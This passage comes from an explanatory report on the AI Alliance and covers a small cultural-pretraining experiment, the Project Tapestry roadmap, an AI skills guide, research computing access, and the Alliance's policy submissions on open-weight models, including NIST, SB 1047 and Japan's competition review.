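Milestone Zero also covered cultural tuning. The Alliance reported that continued pretraining on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but failed to significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. For example, a model's survey answers might shift towards respecting elders, while its advice to a user who describes a family quarrel stays the same.

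The Alliance's description closely matches an experiment in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, which the contributor jneums (2026) submitted to the project's code repository in June. One copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family life, and another on Arabic articles about weather, sport and mathematics. If the first copy moved closer to Egyptian values than the second did, the cause would be the content of the articles and not just the language.

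Both copies then answered ten questions in Arabic, based on the World Values Survey. Their answers placed each copy on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Egypt and Sweden are about 1.5 apart on each axis.

The copy trained on value-laden articles ended up 0.051 closer to Egypt than the other copy. This difference is probably real, since it is about three times the standard deviation across four different selections of articles (0.017), but it is tiny. The first copy had moved only 0.039 towards Egypt from the original model, so the experiment missed the pass mark of 0.05 that jneums had set in advance.

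An earlier run had looked much stronger, with an effect more than seven times the noise. But jneums had estimated the noise by repeating the training on the same articles with different random seeds, which gave nearly identical results. Changing the articles showed how much the result depended on which ones the model was trained on. To their credit, jneums explained this in the write-up instead of keeping the better number.

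The effect disappeared in the version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, which is the kind of model people talk to. In early runs with English questions, telling the original model to answer as an Egyptian worked better than training it. With Arabic questions, that advantage mostly disappeared, but training was not clearly better either. Training on much more text might change these results, since the corpora in these runs were very small by pretraining standards.

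### What comes next

Milestone One, due to run from September to November 2026, had three tasks: to move from two sites to many and work out how often unequal sites should merge, to close the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and to turn draft rules for data into a framework that partners could sign. Common Crawl, the privacy software developer OpenMined and the mobile operators' association GSMA joined for this stage. By 30 November the Alliance had published no results and its project page still listed the three tasks as the next things to test, so it is unknown whether the partners met the milestone.

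| Date | Planned stage |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | First commitments, demonstrations and a prototype data catalog |
| September 2026 | Training platform for many sites, with a first legal and data framework |
| End of 2026 | A small base model trained from scratch, and the first derivatives |
| First half of 2027 | Early use by industry and governments, and larger training runs |
| Summer 2027 or later | An attempt at frontier scale, if there is enough computing power, data and money |

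The Alliance aims to build a model that performs better than any other, but there are good reasons to doubt that a consortium can do this. The AI Alliance estimates that conventional frontier training costs more than $200 million, and Tapestry has to raise such sums from institutions that also want money for their own national programmes. The technical record is also modest. Flower Labs (2025) reported using federated training to build a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, and later one with 7 billion, both far smaller than the models leading laboratories train. Those laboratories will also keep improving their models while the partners negotiate.

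The Alliance replies that the partners have data the leading companies lack. Those companies have already trained on the public web, and the Alliance cites a 2024 projection by Villalobos and colleagues that they could use up the stock of public human text between about 2026 and 2032. Industrial records, scientific archives and texts in less common languages are mostly outside that stock. Their owners often can't or won't hand them to a company in another country, but might contribute through deltas. In the Alliance's view, the partner institutions already have the computing power and talent between them but lack coordination.

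The argument about data is the strongest part of this reply, but it depends on two further assumptions. Private data would have to improve a general model overall, not only in the owner's field. The data would also have to remain useful once merged into the base as deltas, and the trouble between the Indian and Australian sites shows how easily that can fail.

Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, one of the project's partners, argues against training on private data at all. Falcon would rather have a model draw on the data when a user asks a question, with the owner controlling access. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. This approach works with any capable model, so it doesn't need a consortium to train one.

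Tapestry could produce useful regional models even if it falls short of the frontier. But the Alliance would find it hard to call that a success, because its workshop report argues that people won't adopt sovereign models at scale if they are much less capable than the leading ones.

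## Education and policy advocacy

Joint projects such as Tapestry need skilled people and laws that let developers publish model weights. The Alliance began working on both in 2024, through training material, computing time for universities and submissions to governments.

### A common list of AI skills

The skills and education group began by trying to define what people need to know about AI. In *What we're doing and why*, Hogan (Meta), Kannan and Logan (both IBM) pointed out that companies and universities were investing in their own programmes, often without telling students clearly what they would learn or what jobs might follow. They thought the Alliance was well placed to get agreement because it includes both employers and universities, while many similar groups include only one. The AI Alliance's *Skills & Education Working Group* page lists a fourth co-lead, Peter Santhanam, also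 of IBM.

In December 2024 the group released the AI Alliance's *Guide to Essential Competencies for AI*, which it wrote with the Aspen Institute, a US nonprofit. The writers reviewed research, existing skills frameworks, job descriptions and curricula, and interviewed leaders in the field. Meta hosted a workshop in September 2024, where academics, company leaders and job-training specialists suggested improvements. These methods were a sensible way to find out what employers and teachers consider important, but they don't show that people with these skills do better at work.

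The guide starts with six "durable competencies" that matter whatever the technology, such as flexibility, creative problem solving and project management. Next come the foundations, or "Level 0", which are basic terms such as "training data" and basic ideas such as the impossibility of removing all bias from AI. The main part covers five areas:

- Responsible use includes privacy, ethics and the risks of misuse.
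- Identifying data limitations means recognising when gaps or bias in the training data make a result unreliable.
- Data analysis covers choosing, cleaning, interpreting and protecting data.
- Machine learning covers systems that learn patterns from data, and how to program them.
- AI logic covers the older, symbolic kind of AI, which follows explicit rules.

Each area has four levels. People with fluency can follow a conversation about AI and do basic tasks with it. Proficiency means solving problems without much help, and expertise extends to adapting AI tools. At the level of mastery, people lead others or build new models. The guide then sets a target for each of seven roles:

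| Role | Responsible use | Data limitations | Data analysis | Machine learning | AI logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice user | Fluency | Fluency | – | – | – |
| User on the job | Proficiency | Proficiency | Fluency | – | – |
| Navigator (teacher, careers adviser) | Proficiency | Proficiency | Fluency | Fluency | Fluency |
| Specialist (doctor, scientist) | Expertise | Expertise | Proficiency | Fluency | Fluency |
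| Decision maker (executive, legislator) | Expertise | Expertise | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency |
| Future technology worker | Expertise | Expertise | Expertise | Expertise | Expertise |
| Expert technology worker | Mastery | Mastery | Mastery | Mastery | Mastery |

A radiologist, one of the specialists, might work at a hospital that is considering buying software that marks possible tumours on scans. Expertise in responsible use would help her decide when the software may access patients' records and when a doctor must check its results. Expertise in data limitations would lead her to ask whether the training scans came from patients like hers. With proficiency in data analysis, she could compare the software's results with the hospital's past cases. Fluency in the last two areas would let her follow the seller's explanation of why a system that learned from scans can't show its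 reasoning as clearly as one that follows written rules.

The Alliance thinks specialists can learn all this in weeks or months, which seems optimistic given that it defines expertise as the ability to apply and even modify AI without support. The guide contains no tests or pass marks. It lists distinguishing accurate from inaccurate results as one demonstration of skill but doesn't specify how often a person must get this right, so two hospitals could certify their staff to very different standards. The detailed profile of navigators also includes targets for project management and leadership, which are not among the five areas and appear to be left over from a draft.

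The Alliance called its guide "one draft of many to come" and did not try to list every skill for every job. For technology jobs, the guide refers readers to a report by the AI-Enabled ICT Workforce Consortium, which expected AI to change 91.5% of those jobs to a moderate or high degree.

Most of the uses partners described at the release were still plans. Faculty at New York University would explore using the guide to revise undergraduate courses, and the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation would explore adding it to JobSIDE, a tool that helps employers describe jobs. Meta said only that it "may" use the guide in its training. IBM had already drawn on the framework for SkillsBuild, its free training programme, but it had also helped pay for and direct the guide. The three courses the guide recommends to novices all come from IBM or Intel, another founding member.

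### Computing time for researchers

Besides its online catalogue, Academic Resources for AI, the Alliance offered universities something more expensive, which was access to computers.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned national pool of computing power, data and models for US researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a two-year pilot in January 2024. According to the AI Alliance, three of its members took part together. Mass Open Cloud, a university computing service in Boston, provided processors and storage. Red Hat contributed software for running AI projects, and IBM Research contributed models and tools. Applicants could propose work on AI itself or use IBM's scientific models. A university lab could, for example, adapt a satellite model to map local floods without paying for GPUs.

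The AI Alliance announced the offer in mid-September 2025, with proposals due by 1 October. Projects could run until July 2026. The arrangement also suited IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, because researchers would learn to use their products.

In March 2025 the Alliance asked the US government to make NAIRR permanent by supporting the CREATE AI Act, a bill in Congress. The NSF has since planned a lasting programme with a "lean" structure that relies on partnerships with technology companies. This gives the Alliance much of what it wanted, but an agency's plan is easier to cancel than a law.

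### What the Alliance told governments in 2024

The guide sets a higher target for legislators' understanding of machine learning than for doctors'. In its review of 2024, the AI Alliance complained that typical legislators don't know enough about AI development, especially open-source development, to write good laws.

In its submissions that year, the Alliance argued that open models have benefits that closed ones lack. A small company can adapt an open model instead of paying to train its own, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to a supplier.

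The Alliance also argued that the developer of a base model shouldn't be solely responsible for what others build with it. The same model might be used to summarise a restaurant's lunch options or the threats from a terrorist group. Its developer can't foresee every use, but the organisation that deploys it knows what it is for and can add suitable checks.

The Alliance said its 2024 submissions had broad consensus among leaders of its member organisations. However, its comments to US and Japanese agencies include a notice that they don't reflect the views of any particular member.

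In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked how the government should treat powerful models with downloadable weights. The AI Alliance argued for the benefits of open models and shared research in its reply, which it introduced in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*. The NTIA received 332 comments, and in its final report in July it advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

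The AI Alliance welcomed this as forward-thinking. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* quotes a more cautious passage, in which the NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency had not accepted that open models are safe, though the Alliance got the result it wanted.

The Alliance had more objections to a 2024 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. A developer can do this with a closed model that runs on its own servers, but not with an open model that runs on other people's computers.

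The AI Alliance asked NIST either to give guidance to everyone involved or to limit developers' duties to the risks they are best placed to reduce. It also wanted NIST to judge models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond what existing technology makes possible. It accepted that NIST should recommend some precautions to open developers. Before release, they should attack their own models to find weaknesses, train them to behave more safely and provide safety tools for users. After release, they should collect reports of harmful output and could pay people who find security flaws.

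### Who should answer for a released model

NIST concentrated on the original developers because they have the most influence over a model's abilities, its safeguards and how others access it. This reasoning is stronger for open models, because their developers' last real chance to prevent harm is before release. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The provider of a closed model can still block a user or correct a fault after release.

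The Alliance's argument about shared responsibility works well for accidents but badly for deliberate misuse, which was a large part of NIST's concern. A clinic that uses a general model to summarise symptoms is in a better position than the developer to test whether it leaves out allergies. But someone who retrains a model to write malware is also the one deploying it, and has no intention of adding checks.

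A better reply is that restricting a model would achieve little if the same person could get equally good help from a search engine or another model. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) also urged policymakers to consider this marginal risk. But someone has to measure it before release, when usually only the developer has the model. The argument therefore supports requiring developers to test their models rather than exempting them from all duties.

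The Alliance objected that reliable tests for many of these risks did not exist yet, and asked NIST to recommend research instead. It was right that NIST couldn't expect developers to follow procedures nobody had written. But the lack of a test is a poor reason to go ahead with an irreversible release.

The Alliance also compared open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and make safer. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, accepted that open-weight models have some of the same benefits but pointed out important differences. The Alliance described one of these differences in its own comments to NIST: a model has no program code that sets out how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can test an open model more freely than a closed one, but they can't find a fault by reading it line by line, as they could with software.

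Both sides therefore accept that developers should test models before release. They disagree about whether the law should require this testing, and about who should be liable if a model causes harm after someone else has changed it.

### California's safety bill

That disagreement was central to SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced to prevent AI catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's sponsors. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess those models' risks and to be able to shut down any they controlled.

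The AI Alliance opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in May 2024 and later urged the governor to veto it, arguing that it would burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on closed models. Other opponents told Fortune (2024) that the bill was vague and made developers afraid of liability for customers' changes to their models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, called it a "light touch, basic safety bill".

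The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee answered the critics in June. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Its shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's own control, so developers would not have to build a kill switch into models that others download.

Very few start-ups could spend enough to reach the cost threshold, so the bill would not directly burden ordinary ones. It could still hurt them indirectly, because many build on models from companies such as Meta, which might stop publishing them if it faced new liability. It is hard to judge how likely that was, particularly from the statements of a coalition that Meta helped to found.

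Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Alliance was one of many opponents, so the veto says little about its influence.

California then considered other ways to govern the most advanced models. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the state's advisers to explain why existing laws weren't enough, and to recommend open-source development as a way to address concerns about AI rather than discuss it only as a matter of transparency.

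The legislature later passed a different bill, SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. It also protects whistleblowers. A developer of an open model can send a report without controlling other people's copies of the model, but may have more trouble learning of the incident. The Alliance had told NIST that developers might have to search news reports and social media for cases of misuse.

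### Competition in Japan

The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper on competition in generative AI in October 2024. The AI Alliance (2024) responded in November and urged the commission to support open models, arguing that they let smaller firms build products without first training a model and put pressure on closed developers to lower their prices.

The commission had already acknowledged the first of these benefits in its own paper, where it noted that open-source models lower the barriers for start-ups and that Japanese companies were adapting them to the Japanese language.

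Japan later described the outcome in the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The commission received 712 comments, interviewed about 50 companies and other parties, and published a report in June 2025. It warned that powerful companies might break competition law by cutting off rivals' access to chips, data or skilled staff, or by tying their own AI models to services customers already depend on. Open models offer only partial protection against this. A start-up can download a model for free but still struggle to afford the chips to run it, and one manufacturer supplies about 80% of those chips.

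### From shared responsibility to national strategy

In 2025 the Alliance began to argue in terms of national strategy. On 14 March the AI Alliance (2025) submitted proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including warnings about Chinese progress and a section on the economic value of open models. That section cites Goldman Sachs and McKinsey forecasts of large gains from generative AI, but the forecasts cover AI in general and don't show how much of the gain depends on the models being open.

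The Alliance asked federal agencies to stop preferring closed models and to prioritize open ones where feasible. The first request is easier to defend than the second, since a closed model may sometimes suit an agency better. The Alliance allowed for extra care in national security and other sensitive uses, and wanted the government to keep enough expertise to test models for security risks.

It also opposed export controls on open models, arguing that they would hurt American companies without stopping rival countries from developing AI. Such controls would be hard to apply to open weights without preventing publication altogether, because anyone abroad can download published weights. According to the NSF's plan for NAIRR, the final Action Plan included an instruction to foster "open, innovative and competitive AI development".

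The AI Alliance describes its aims in Europe as open innovation, responsible adoption and technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. It planned a policy roundtable for 2025, led by ETH Zurich, on putting the EU's AI Act into practice. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and the Alliance cited this as an example for California to follow.

Sovereignty is also the main theme in Asia. The AI Alliance set up a Japanese chapter to develop AI for the country's culture, economy and industry. It announced an expansion to Indonesia in April 2026 and closer work with Vietnam and India in October. A month later, IBM and two Indian partners, BharatGen and NxtGen, published a design for an Indian "sovereign stack", the full set of hardware and software needed to run AI. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen argued that users must be able to see how such a system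 works, even if it is kept inside the country.

The trade association now handles the Alliance's advocacy, and Project Tapestry gives it a practical example. The association's message varies with the audience. It told Washington that open models would lead other countries to build on American technology and help the United States set international standards. In Asia and Europe, it presents open models as a way to depend less on foreign technology. A country that downloads an American model gains some independence because nobody can switch off its copy, but it still relies on the American developer for the next version.
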